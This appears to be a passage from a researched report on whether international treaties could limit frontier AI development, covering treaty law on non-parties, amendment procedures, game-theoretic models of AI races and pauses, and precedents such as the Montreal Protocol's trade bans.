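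The objection is much stronger for small clusters, secret military sites and research, where no existing method could give Washington that confidence. It also gets stronger as algorithms improve. If their efficiency tripled each year, then after two years the hidden 1,000 chips would need less than 11 months, instead of almost eight years, to match what had taken 10²⁶ FLOP. All of this assumes that China has joined. If it stayed out, American satellites could still photograph its data centres, but inspectors could not go inside to see what the chips were running.

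## Could an international body make the limits binding?

An international body normally has authority only over states that have accepted it, so China could lawfully turn away inspectors from a body it had not joined. States can agree in advance to let a body set new limits for them, and the shipping, aviation and ozone agreements already work roughly this way. The UN Security Council can impose rules on states that never agreed to them, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

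### The rule of consent

Under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a 1969 agreement on how treaties work, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a state outside it without that state's consent. *Article 34*, a scholarly chapter on the rule, derives it from the sovereignty and independence of states. The United States never ratified the Convention but generally recognises it as an authoritative restatement of customary law, according to NOAA, the US oceans agency. Washington therefore accepts the rule that would protect it if it refused to join a treaty limiting AI development.

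A third state can still accept a single duty under a treaty without joining it. Under Article 35, the parties must intend to create the duty, and the third state must accept it expressly in writing. Borvia, the hypothetical chip maker, might refuse to join a treaty on training compute but promise in writing to sell no chips to countries outside the treaty. This could suit a government that wants a limit but dislikes the body that would run it.

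Rights are easier to create because, under Article 36, a third state is presumed to agree to them unless it indicates otherwise. A state that uses such a right must keep to its conditions. For example, the parties could offer outside states access to approved medical models on condition that those states admit inspectors.

Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it must still not defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it won't become a party. A government can end this duty with a letter, as the United States did in 2002 with the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court.

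### Customary law and the persistent objector

Customary international law can bind a state that has not signed a treaty. Article 38 of the Vienna Convention allows a treaty rule to become custom, and the International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law* (2018) set out the requirements. State practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, and states must follow the rule because they believe the law requires it. There is no minimum period, so a custom could in principle form within a few years.

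Most countries could do little to create a custom against frontier development. Avela, for example, trains no frontier models because it has no chips, and abstaining for that reason doesn't help create a custom. The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* quote a 1927 judgment in which the Permanent Court of International Justice held that abstaining creates a custom only when states feel a duty to abstain.

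The actions of the few capable states would matter much more. In 1996 the International Court of Justice found that the continuing practice of deterrence hindered the emergence of a customary rule against using nuclear weapons, even though a belief that their use was illegal was beginning to form. If American and Chinese companies kept training larger models with their governments' approval, a customary ban on such training would face the same difficulty.

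Even if a customary rule did form, it wouldn't bind a persistent objector, which is a state that objects while the rule is forming, makes its objection clear to other states and maintains it. According to the International Law Commission, such a state doesn't have to protest on every occasion, especially once its position is well known. No customary limit on frontier AI is forming yet, but if one were, Trump's and Kratsios's speeches at the UN in September would be good evidence of an American objection.

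### How sector bodies change their rules

Limits on AI would need frequent revision, and the default rule for amending treaties is badly suited to that. Under Article 40 of the Vienna Convention, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. If a body lowered a compute cap from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP, the parties that accepted the change would have the new cap and the rest would keep the old one. Sector agreements often avoid this by including a faster amendment procedure in the original treaty. A state consents to the procedure when it joins, so later changes can bind it without another ratification.

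The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, uses a procedure called tacit acceptance, in which silence counts as consent. Under its main safety treaty, SOLAS, two-thirds of the parties voting in a committee can adopt a technical amendment. The parties then have two years to object, or as little as one if the committee chooses. The amendment fails if more than a third of them object, or if the objectors have at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect six months later for every party that has not objected. The previous version of SOLAS required two-thirds of the parties to accept each amendment actively, and several sets of amendments never took effect because too few governments acted.

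States that do not join give up their vote on these rules. In October 2026, the upper house of Austria's parliament approved joining the part of another IMO treaty that covers air pollution and greenhouse gases from ships. OTS's *KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026) reports that one aim was to give Austria, a landlocked country, a vote on how shipping should decarbonise.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is faster but allows more exceptions. Two-thirds of its 36-member Council can adopt a standard, which normally takes effect after about three months unless a majority of all member states disapprove. But a state that finds the standard impracticable, or wants a different rule, can notify ICAO of the difference and follow its own practice instead. This works in aviation because a pilot who knows about a local difference can often plan for it. Under the same procedure, a country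 like Castrel, which has its own frontier developers, could notify the AI body that its companies would train above the cap, then let them do so without breaking any rule.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has the strictest procedure. Its parties can adjust the timetable for phasing out a chemical already covered by the treaty. They must first try to reach consensus, but if that fails, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. The adjustment binds every party six months after formal notice, including those that voted against it. In 2007 the parties used this procedure to bring forward the phase-out of HCFCs, a group of refrigerant chemicals, by ten years. In practice they have always reached consensus, though the possibility of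 a vote presumably makes it harder for one government to hold out for concessions.

### Which procedure would suit a compute threshold?

The table shows how far the compute needed for a given capability would fall during each procedure, at the yearly factors of 3 to 60 used earlier. It covers only the time after the vote.

| Procedure | Shortest usual wait | Can one party avoid the change? | Fall in compute needed by then |
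|---|---|---|---|
| IMO tacit acceptance (SOLAS) | 18 months | Yes, by objecting | 5-fold to 460-fold |
| ICAO standard | About 3 months | Yes, by filing a difference | 1.3-fold to 2.8-fold |
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | 6 months | No, unless it leaves the treaty | 1.7-fold to 7.7-fold |

The Montreal procedure looks like the best fit. It is slower than ICAO's, but a cap that Castrel can opt out of is of little use, however quickly it can be changed. If six months proved too long, the treaty could lower the cap automatically every January unless two-thirds of the parties voted to stop it.

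The voting rule would determine which states could block changes to the limits. SOLAS lets states with half the world's tonnage block an amendment, and an AI treaty might use computing power instead of tonnage. The United States, which has three-quarters of the capacity in the largest known AI clusters, could then block any change alone, but China could not. The treaty could instead adapt the Montreal Protocol's double majority by requiring a majority of the states with frontier developers and a majority of the rest. If only the United States and China had frontier developers, each would have a veto, because a majority of two states is both of them. China would probably prefer this rule. It might also be the only rule the United States would accept, because a government that can't opt out of a change will want to be able to block it.

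Parties to the Montreal Protocol can use adjustments to tighten controls on a listed chemical, but adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. An AI body with similar powers could lower a compute cap but could not add a ban on research.

National courts may not enforce later decisions either. In 2006 an American appeals court treated decisions by the parties to the Montreal Protocol on exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide as political commitments, not enforceable domestic law. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, a state can't use its domestic law to excuse a breach of a treaty, but a company in Texas might be able to ignore the new cap until Congress acted.

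Consensus rules make binding limits even harder to agree on. In November 2026, the 128 parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to work towards an accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, but left open whether it would be binding. Nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty, according to The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, and any one of them could have blocked the text.

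Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of essays on possible models for governing AI, notes that states were more likely to accept formal treaty commitments at the end of the Second World War, when they founded ICAO. Governments today may be less willing to let a new body change their obligations by majority vote.

### The Security Council

The Security Council can bind all 193 UN members, because each agreed to carry out the Council's decisions when it joined the UN. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Council must first find a threat to peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then authorise force or require states to impose sanctions. If a Council decision conflicts with another treaty, the duty under the Charter prevails.

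The Council has usually used these powers in particular crises, but it has also made general rules. It unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004, after the exposure of a network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan that sold nuclear technology. The resolution forbids states to help non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Every state must also control related materials and exports, and outlaw attempts by non-state actors to obtain these weapons. Pakistan, then an elected member, voted in favour but questioned whether 15 states should legislate for the whole world.

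A Security Council resolution on frontier AI could follow Resolution 1540 and require every state to prohibit private companies from training models above a threshold and to license exports of AI chips. But Resolution 1540 is aimed at non-state actors and does not require the nuclear powers to give up their weapons, so an AI version would leave government laboratories free to keep training such models. States would also have to pass and enforce their own laws, and the committee that oversees Resolution 1540 can review states' reports but can't punish states that fail to comply.

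A Chapter VII decision by the UN Security Council needs nine votes out of 15, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain) can veto it. A permanent member can even veto measures against itself, because the duty to abstain from voting on one's own dispute covers only decisions on peaceful settlement. The United States and China can therefore each block any limit the Council tries to impose on them. No country can veto a General Assembly resolution, but resolutions on such matters are only recommendations and, as the International Law Commission points out, can't create customary law by themselves.

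The Council would be more useful if Washington and Beijing had already agreed on a limit. It could then extend the limit to Avela and every other country that had stayed out, provided that Russia, France and Britain didn't veto the measure and enough other members voted for it. Countries such as India might well object that the two leading AI powers were using the Council to keep everyone else behind.

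### The Council of Europe convention

One binding treaty on AI already exists, though it is not yet in force. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened it for signature in Vilnius. The treaty covers AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It would require parties to assess risks, provide remedies for human rights violations and make sure that AI systems are not used to undermine democratic institutions.

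These duties apply directly to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. Each party can either apply the treaty's principles to other companies or take "other appropriate measures". Norway has promised to apply the principles, while Ukraine has chosen other measures.

The treaty exempts much of what a limit on AI development would need to cover. It does not apply to national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train a model of any size without breaching rules made under the treaty, provided its testing posed no such risk. Parties must consider whether to ban certain uses of AI, but they do not have to consider banning its development.

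Negotiators couldn't easily turn the convention into a limit on AI development later. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers must approve any amendment, and every party must then accept it, so one government could block it. GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), a study of the negotiations, concludes that the exemptions for companies and national security will probably weaken the treaty, although other compromises made it easier for more countries to join.

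The convention has 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan but not China, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. As of October 2026, only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May. The convention enters into force only after five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU isn't a member state, so the convention needed four more ratifications, including at least three from member states. Even if all four came in December 2026, it would not take effect until 1 April 2027, because the text sets a waiting period of at least three months.

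Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) suggests that governments may be slow to ratify partly because doing so can require new laws and a parliamentary vote. They may also be wary of the conference of parties, which would start interpreting the treaty once it was in force. Signing already lets them say they support AI rules based on human rights. If a treaty this mild has attracted one ratification in two years, a compute cap that depended on dozens of ratifications could be out of date before it took effect.

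### Legal duty and practical effect

McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argue that these treaties will never bind illiberal states, and that countries cheat when their security or prosperity is at stake. They conclude that the United States should not accept binding constraints on its own AI industry. But refusing to join and cheating are separate problems. China would have no legal duty under a treaty it refused to join. If it joined, it would have the same legal duty as any democracy, and the difficulty would be verifying its compliance.

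A treaty can also affect a state that it doesn't bind. If Borvia joins and promises to sell chips only to members, Avela may still lawfully train any model it likes, but it can no longer buy Borvia's chips. This doesn't violate the rule of consent, because the duty falls on Borvia. Parties to the Montreal Protocol similarly restrict trade with non-parties. Port inspections and financial blacklists also put pressure on ships and banks from countries that have not accepted the rules.

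Governments can shape AI development abroad without a treaty. *International AI Institutions* lists export controls on AI chips among the national measures that can do this. Rules on market access can have a similar effect if foreign companies change their products to keep their customers. But companies can also give up the market, and McBride and Thierer note that several have refused to release AI models in the EU.

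The parties would also have to respect their existing agreements with the holdout. Under Article 30 of the Vienna Convention, when two states share an older treaty and only one of them joins a newer one on the same subject, the older treaty still governs relations between them. If Castrel and the coalition's members all belonged to the World Trade Organization, Castrel would keep its WTO rights, and the coalition would have to justify its trade restrictions under a WTO exception, such as the one for national security.

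## When does one absent state defeat an agreement?

One absent state defeats an agreement if it can do most of the damage by itself, or if its absence means the other states would be better off not joining either. Both could be true of Castrel, the hypothetical country that already trains frontier models. Economists have studied this problem in environmental treaties for decades, and several researchers have recently built similar models for AI.

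### Why a treaty has to enforce itself

Because states can refuse to join a treaty and can usually leave one after giving notice, the economist Scott Barrett looks for self-enforcing treaties, which no party would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), he found that such treaties achieve little when many countries share a resource.

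Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, thinks participation is a harder problem than compliance, though negotiators often worry more about cheating than about states that stay out. The worst a party can do is behave as if it had never joined, so a penalty that stops states from leaving will also stop smaller breaches. This assumes that other states can see the breach, which they might not if it involves a hidden cluster of chips. Governments may also not believe a threat of harsh punishment, because carrying it out would usually hurt the punisher too.

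### Ten equal states

Suppose there are ten equal states. Each state that restrains itself loses 8 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 3. If *k* states restrain themselves, each of them gets 3*k* − 8 and each of the others gets 3*k*.

If all ten take part, each gets 30 − 8 = 22, and if none does, each gets 0. Every state would prefer full participation to none, but full participation isn't stable. A state that leaves saves 8 and loses only the 3 it gained from its own restraint, so its payoff rises from 22 to 27.

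A group of *k* states gains from restraint only if 3*k* is more than 8, so the smallest group that gains has three members. Each member gets 9 − 8 = 1, while each of the seven outsiders gets 9. None of the three will leave. If one did, the other two would lose 2 each by continuing, so they would stop, and the state that left would get 0 instead of 1. A fourth state has no reason to join, since it would get 12 − 8 = 4 instead of 9. The treaty therefore stays at three parties, and the world gets 66 in total out of a possible 220.

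Even with 100 states, the stable number would still be three. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) uses slightly different numbers and also finds a stable group of three, however many countries there are.

The stable number depends on the problem, though. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, finds that full cooperation can fail with only three countries on some problems and hold with 200 on others. If restraint cost 29 in the example instead of 8, all ten states would join. If one then left, the other nine would lose by continuing, so the treaty would collapse. But each state would gain only 1 from full participation. Barrett calls it depressing that cooperation is often hardest to sustain when it would achieve the most.

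Suppose the cost is 8 again, but each outsider now loses 1 for every state that has joined, perhaps because the parties restrict trade with outsiders. If *k* states have joined, an outsider gets 3*k* − *k* = 2*k*, and a state that joins them gets 3(*k* + 1) − 8 = 3*k* − 5. Joining is better when 3*k* − 5 is greater than 2*k*, which means *k* is greater than 5.

| Other states that have joined | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out, no penalty | Payoff from staying out, with penalty |
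|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 6 | 13 | 18 | 12 |
| 9 | 22 | 27 | 18 |

Once six states have joined, every other state gains by joining too, and full participation becomes stable. Economists call this a tipping point, and the Montreal Protocol is the best-known real case. But a treaty with three parties is also stable, because a fourth would get 4 by joining and 6 by staying out. The treaty could stall at three parties unless it took effect only after six states had joined.

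The penalty is also unrealistic, because the parties lose nothing by imposing it. If outsiders retaliate and each party loses 1 for every outsider, the tipping point rises from six to eight.

Unlike with ozone, a state that stays out of an AI agreement may gain from facing fewer competitors. If that gain is worth 1 for every state that joins, it exactly cancels the penalty for staying out. Staying out is then worth 3*k* again, while joining is still worth 3*k* − 5, so there is no tipping point.

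### Nordhaus's climate club

In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" that would use trade in this way. Its members would adopt a common carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on imports from non-members. He modelled the world as 15 regions, with carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide and tariffs from zero to 10%. Without a tariff, the only stable coalitions cut emissions very little. A small tariff produced a large club at the lower carbon prices, but high participation was harder to get at the higher prices.

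Barrett and Dannenberg object that Nordhaus assumes all countries would promise beforehand not to retaliate. A country that faces a new tariff usually does better by imposing one of its own, so the promise isn't credible. When they allow retaliation, either the club fails completely or it has a tipping point, where a country does better by joining only if more than half of the others join. In the second case, a government that thinks the others are as likely to stay out as to join will find it safer to stay out. Nordhaus used a computer algorithm to find stable clubs, which hides how hard it would be for real governments to form one.

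They tested this on students in Germany, who played for money in groups of five. The players could contribute to a common good or keep more for themselves, and each group voted on whether free riders should lose the benefits of trade. In one version, trade was worth relatively little and a single vote was enough to introduce the penalty. All 20 groups tried it, but fewer than half managed to cooperate. In another version, the penalty needed four votes out of five, and everyone who voted for it had to contribute. Only three-quarters of the groups tried it, but those groups did cooperate. Students playing for small sums are a poor guide to how governments behave, but the result suggests that a few states should not start imposing penalties before enough others have committed.

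The tariff also has to cost a country more than it gains by staying out. A country that avoids a carbon price saves some money, but a government that expects AI to decide which country leads the world, as Trump seems to, would accept a much higher tariff.

### Does AI safety depend on the least careful state?

Barrett, in *Why cooperate?*, divides global public goods (benefits that reach every country, whether or not it helped to provide them) into those that depend on the total effort of all states, those that depend on the states that contribute least, and those that one state or a small group can supply. Cutting greenhouse gases depends on total effort, so the world can do it without Monaco or Montenegro, as a review of the book, also called *Why Cooperate?*, points out. Eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest participant, because the disease could have spread again from any country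 that still had it. A missile system that could divert an asteroid would protect everyone, and only one capable state needs to build it.

Restraint on frontier AI shares features with all three. If a single uncontrolled model could harm everyone, safety depends on the least careful builder. But each builder adds to the risk, so every state that stops helps a little. And one laboratory might discover a way to control AI that everyone else could use.

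Suppose Castrel and two other states are building frontier AI, and each has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe over some period. The chance that none of them causes one is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9%, so the total risk is 27.1%. If the other two stop, the risk falls to 10%. The agreement has cut the risk by almost two-thirds, although Castrel's refusal has kept it from eliminating the risk. The table shows how other assumptions change the result.

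| Assumption | Total risk if all three build | Risk if only Castrel builds |
|---|---|---|
| Each state has an independent 10% risk | 27.1% | 10% |
| Castrel speeds up when the others stop, and its risk doubles | 27.1% | 20% |
| Castrel speeds up when the others stop, and its risk triples | 27.1% | 30% |
| Castrel is reckless (25%) and the others are careful (2% each) | 28.0% | 25% |
| Castrel learned mainly from the others, and its risk falls by four-fifths when they stop | 27.1% | 2% |
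| All three would fail together, from the same flaw | 10% | 10% |

If Castrel speeds up, the agreement still reduces the risk as long as Castrel's own risk stays below 27.1%. Castrel might not speed up, because it would have fewer rivals to beat, but it might also gain their customers and some of their researchers.

Recklessness is a bigger problem. If Castrel accounts for nearly all of the danger, the two careful states reduce the total risk by only three percentage points when they give up their own AI development. A slight increase in Castrel's speed would cancel that reduction.

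The most hopeful case is that Castrel has been copying the leaders, because it loses its main source of progress when they stop publishing and releasing models. But it could keep learning from their past work until it caught up, so the fall in risk might be temporary.

The result also depends on the risks being independent. If all the developers use the same training methods, they may share the same flaw, and stopping two of them would then reduce the overall risk much less.

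### Models of an AI agreement

People who want their country to race usually treat AI as a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out this reasoning to argue against it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every cognitive task.) Two states get 3 each if both hold back and 2 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer neither racing to both racing.

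This reasoning assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that it would let its owner dominate everyone else, that a country's security depends on who gets it, and that a rival is racing or will start to. It also assumes that racing alone is worth more than joint restraint. If the danger of an accident cut the value of racing alone from 4 to 2.5, each state would hold back as long as it expected the other to do the same.

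*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models that danger. Two states each decide once whether to race to superintelligence or pause. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which would harm both countries. A state that pauses avoids causing a catastrophe itself but is less likely to win. A safe win is worth 1, and the harm from losing control is measured on the same scale.

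Suppose the two states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing, and a small lead makes a large difference to who wins. If the harm from losing control is below about 1.6, the formulas imply that both states race. If it is above about 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does. Between those values, each state pauses if it trusts the other to pause and races if it doesn't. Both thresholds fall if losing the race is less bad or if it is harder to predict who would win.

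The model also produces a case called Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both followed the same policy, and the harm from losing control is set at 2. Racing while the leader pauses raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%, so it races. The leader still does better by pausing, and the risk of catastrophe is about 6%, compared with 15% if both race. This result looks encouraging for a partial agreement only because a "pause" in this model is temporary and the pausing state still wins 62% of the time. A state that had really stopped building couldn't count on those odds.

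Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see loss of control as more damaging, which would make a moratorium more likely. Their evidence includes open letters, opinion polls, new safety institutes and Biden's 2023 executive order. But Trump has revoked that order and mocks the warnings, so the government of the country with most of the frontier developers may have come to see loss of control as less damaging. Two of the authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence.

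Aarne and Petrie, who proposed the security hardware for AI chips discussed earlier, ask when a state would enter or keep an agreement. They value equal cooperation at 1 and both defeat and catastrophe at 0. A state should cooperate if *V* × (1 − *p*) × *w* is less than 1, where *V* is the value of winning a race, *p* is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and *w* is the state's chance of winning if it breaks the agreement first. If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the state should cooperate as long as its chance of winning by breaking the agreement first is below 74%.

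Aarne and Petrie apply the same test to joining. A leader with an 80% chance of winning would stay out at those values. It would join if it thought the risk of catastrophe was above about 17%, or if the laggard offered concessions that raised the agreement's value to it from 1 to more than 1.08. If it thought the risk was above one-third, it would join whatever its chance of winning. (The paper puts this cut-off at 1/*V*, or two-thirds, but its inequality gives 1 − 1/*V*.) They admit that states would probably rather be conquered by other humans than destroyed by AI. Allowing for that preference would make racing more tempting.

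### Why an agreement might run out of time

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long a joint pause could last between a leader and a follower six months behind. In the main example, the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's work. It gains less and less from that work as it gets closer, so it would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped.

Both countries' computing power doubles every six months during the pause, so a follower that secretly restarts later can catch up faster. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years, even though the gap between the two countries' models hasn't changed.

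The leader must detect the restart within that time. If inspectors make an average of *m* findings a month and the leader has *w* months to respond, the chance of catching the follower in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*). Gan assigns each government a value of 2.5 for a joint pause, 1 for a race and 3.2 for a secret restart that gets no response. With these values, cheating stops being better for the follower than the joint pause once *mw* reaches ln[(3.2 − 1)/(2.5 − 1)], or 0.383.

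Neither government will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring, because that is how much more a joint pause is worth than a race. Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27*m*, so *m* can't exceed 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The leader therefore needs at least 0.383/0.056, or 6.9 months, to respond. After 18.9 months of the pause, the follower can catch up in less time than that, and both governments would rather race than pay for enough monitoring.

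The date is much less certain than the mechanism, because Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration. At half the monitoring cost, the agreement lasts until month 31.8, and at double the cost it can't start. It also can't start at the original cost if the follower has as much computing power as the leader, because the follower would then catch up in 4.4 months. Deterrence here means only that cheating doesn't benefit the cheater on average, and at the minimum level of monitoring a secret restart would still succeed 68% of the time.

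### What changes with a third state

Roussel and colleagues, Aarne and Petrie, and Gan all model two players. This makes punishment simple, because if one state breaks the agreement, the other has no agreement left to protect and can start building again. With ten states the threat is much weaker. If one leaves the full agreement in the earlier example, the other nine still get 27 − 8 = 19 each by carrying on and nothing by stopping, so they would probably carry on, and the state that left knows this. A standard result shows that patient states can sustain full cooperation through such threats, but Barrett notes that it can fail with three or more players if they can renegotiate.

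Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would shrink the range of conditions in which pausing is rational. Their finding that two self-interested states could settle on a moratorium may therefore not apply when there are several builders. Their general point, that governments will accept more restraint if they have a greater fear of catastrophe, probably still applies.

Aarne and Petrie's 74% figure depends even more directly on there being no third builder, because they assume cooperation avoids the danger altogether. Suppose Castrel stays outside and has a 30% chance of either causing a catastrophe or dominating everyone. Cooperation between the other two is then worth 0.7 instead of 1. If nothing else changes, the ceiling on *w* falls from 74% to 52%, so a state with only slightly better than even odds of winning would break the agreement.

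Gan's figure of 18.9 months also assumes that no other country is building. A third builder would make a joint pause worth less, so governments would pay for less monitoring and the agreement would end sooner. But catch-up time shrinks regardless of the number of countries involved, because any state whose computing power keeps growing could catch up faster with leaders that had stopped, whether or not it had signed the agreement.

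### Buying time or giving up the lead?

Opponents of partial limits argue that careful countries would slow down while reckless ones carried on. MIRI takes this objection seriously and adds that researchers might move to countries outside the agreement. Companies there could undercut competitors that had to pay for safety and monitoring, and those competitors would then lobby their own governments not to join.

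MIRI argues that a partial agreement can still work if its members control the supply of chips, since the chips that outsiders already own would wear out or become obsolete. This would stop Avela, but Castrel could keep building in the meantime. MIRI itself says the United States and China would have to take part.

Gan's simulations give some support to both sides. If the leader and follower race at full speed, the risk of catastrophe is 80%. If the leader stops for 12 months and spends the time on safety research, the risk falls to 29%, even though the follower keeps building. If the leader instead uses all its computing power to serve customers during those 12 months, the risk is still 71% and the follower overtakes it. A domestic cap on monthly risk raises the risk of catastrophe to 97%, because the cap slows the leader near the end, when the models are most dangerous, and lets the follower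 catch up.

These results assume that whichever country finishes first ends the danger from the other, perhaps by building a defence. If the holdout carries on after the leader finishes, the leader's 12-month pause reduces the risk only from 99% to 94%. The scenario assumes a very high risk, but the gap between 29% and 94% shows how much the result depends on what the holdout does next.

A short pause without Castrel could therefore be worthwhile if the parties were ahead of it, used the time for safety research and had some way to limit the danger from Castrel later. If Castrel were ahead, pausing would remove the risk from the parties' own models, but they would have no lead to use for that research. The decades-long halt that MIRI has in mind would not work in either case, because Castrel would have plenty of time to build superintelligence by itself.

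## How do treaties on chemicals and waste treat trade with non-parties?

The Montreal Protocol, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Basel Convention on hazardous waste all ban at least some trade with states that have not joined. Each now has at least 190 parties, but it is hard to say how many joined because of the trade bans. The best evidence comes from the Montreal Protocol, whose bans probably helped persuade South Korea to join. China and India held out until richer countries agreed to share the cost. Exceptions in the Basel Convention have let the United States stay outside it for decades and still trade hazardous waste with most of its usual partners.

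### What Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol bans

Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol stops parties from trading with non-parties in the chemicals that the treaty controls. Under the current text, published on the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) website, parties had to ban imports of the main CFCs (used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam) and halons (used in fire extinguishers) from 1 January 1990, and exports from 1 January 1993. The original 1987 text, also published by UNEP, applied the export ban only to exports by developing countries. The parties added similar bans as they brought more chemicals under control.

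The parties to the Montreal Protocol also restricted trade in finished goods, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). A list of six kinds of product containing CFCs or halons, including refrigerators, car air conditioners and portable fire extinguishers, took effect in May 1992. Parties then had a year to ban imports of these products from non-parties. They considered doing the same for products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. An expert panel advised against this in 1993 because inspectors would often find no trace of the chemical, and the parties dropped the idea.

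Paragraph 8 allows parties to trade with a non-party despite the bans if their meeting finds that it fully complies with the controls and has submitted data showing this. Under paragraph 9, a state that has not accepted the controls on a particular chemical counts as a non-party for that chemical, even if it has joined the treaty.

Another rule gave exporting countries a reason to persuade their customers to join the protocol. The protocol defines a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports, but since 1993 parties can no longer subtract exports to non-parties. A party that made 100 tonnes of CFCs and sold 20 to a non-party would therefore have to report consumption of 100 tonnes, not 80.

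### Why countries joined the Montreal Protocol

Only 46 countries ratified the Montreal Protocol at first, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*, but they included all the major producers. The treaty had 163 parties by September 1997, and membership became universal in 2009.

South Korea is the best example of trade pressure. In 1990 its factories made 52% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it used, up from 36% the year before. It could probably have become self-sufficient, so a ban on selling it CFCs would not have hurt it for long. But it had exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, and it risked losing access to its main markets in the United States and Europe. It joined the Montreal Protocol in 1992. The threat to its exports seems to have worked, even though the parties decided in 1993 that a ban on goods made with CFCs was impractical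 and never imposed one.

The trade bans did much less to attract poorer countries. Developing countries that used little of the chemicals got ten extra years to comply, yet apart from Mexico very few joined before 1990. India and China, which together had almost 40% of the world's population, said they would join only if they received adequate financial help. In London in 1990, the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of complying. They set its budget at $160 million for 1991 to 1993, plus $80 million to cover China and India, and later added $1.05 billion for 1994 to 1999. Developing countries hold half of the 14 seats on the committee that approves the spending.

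Membership grew rapidly after the London meeting. The money and the trade bans could each explain this, because the import ban had begun only a few months earlier and the same meeting extended export bans to richer parties. The OECD thinks the fund was critical for bringing in China and India, and so for reaching the point at which the trade bans made joining worthwhile for almost everyone else. It also says that nobody can measure how much each factor contributed.

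Cheap substitutes made the decision easier. Some electronics makers found cleaning methods that cost less than CFCs, although companies had insisted in 1987 that there were no affordable alternatives. The World Bank's projects for the fund cost roughly $5,000 for each tonne of chemicals they would phase out. Substitutes can't be the whole explanation, though, because consumption of the main CFCs and halons almost doubled in China and almost tripled in India between 1986 and 1994, when the treaty still let developing countries increase their use.

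American leadership explains how the Montreal Protocol began better than how it spread. The United States banned CFCs in non-essential aerosols in 1978 and then pushed for international controls. DuPont, the biggest American CFC producer, announced in 1986 that substitutes could be on the market within five years. But these steps did not persuade many developing countries to join before there was a fund to help them comply.

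*Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2022) also found statistical evidence that countries ratified amendments to the protocol faster when they liberalised trade. This fits the idea that countries with more trade have more to lose by staying out, but countries that open their markets may also be keener on treaties in general.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

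Many chemicals that can be used in weapons also have ordinary uses, so the Chemical Weapons Convention sorts them into three lists, called schedules. The treaty's Verification Annex contains the trade rules for each schedule, and Rautenbach and Kumar explain them in *Chemical Weapons Convention*.

| List | Examples | Trade with non-parties | Provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, ricin, mustard gas | None | Part VI, paragraph 1 |
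| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol (textile dyeing), DMMP (flame retardant) | None since 29 April 2000 | Part VII, paragraph 31 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene (plastics), triethanolamine (cosmetics) | Parties may export with a certificate | Part VIII, paragraph 26 |

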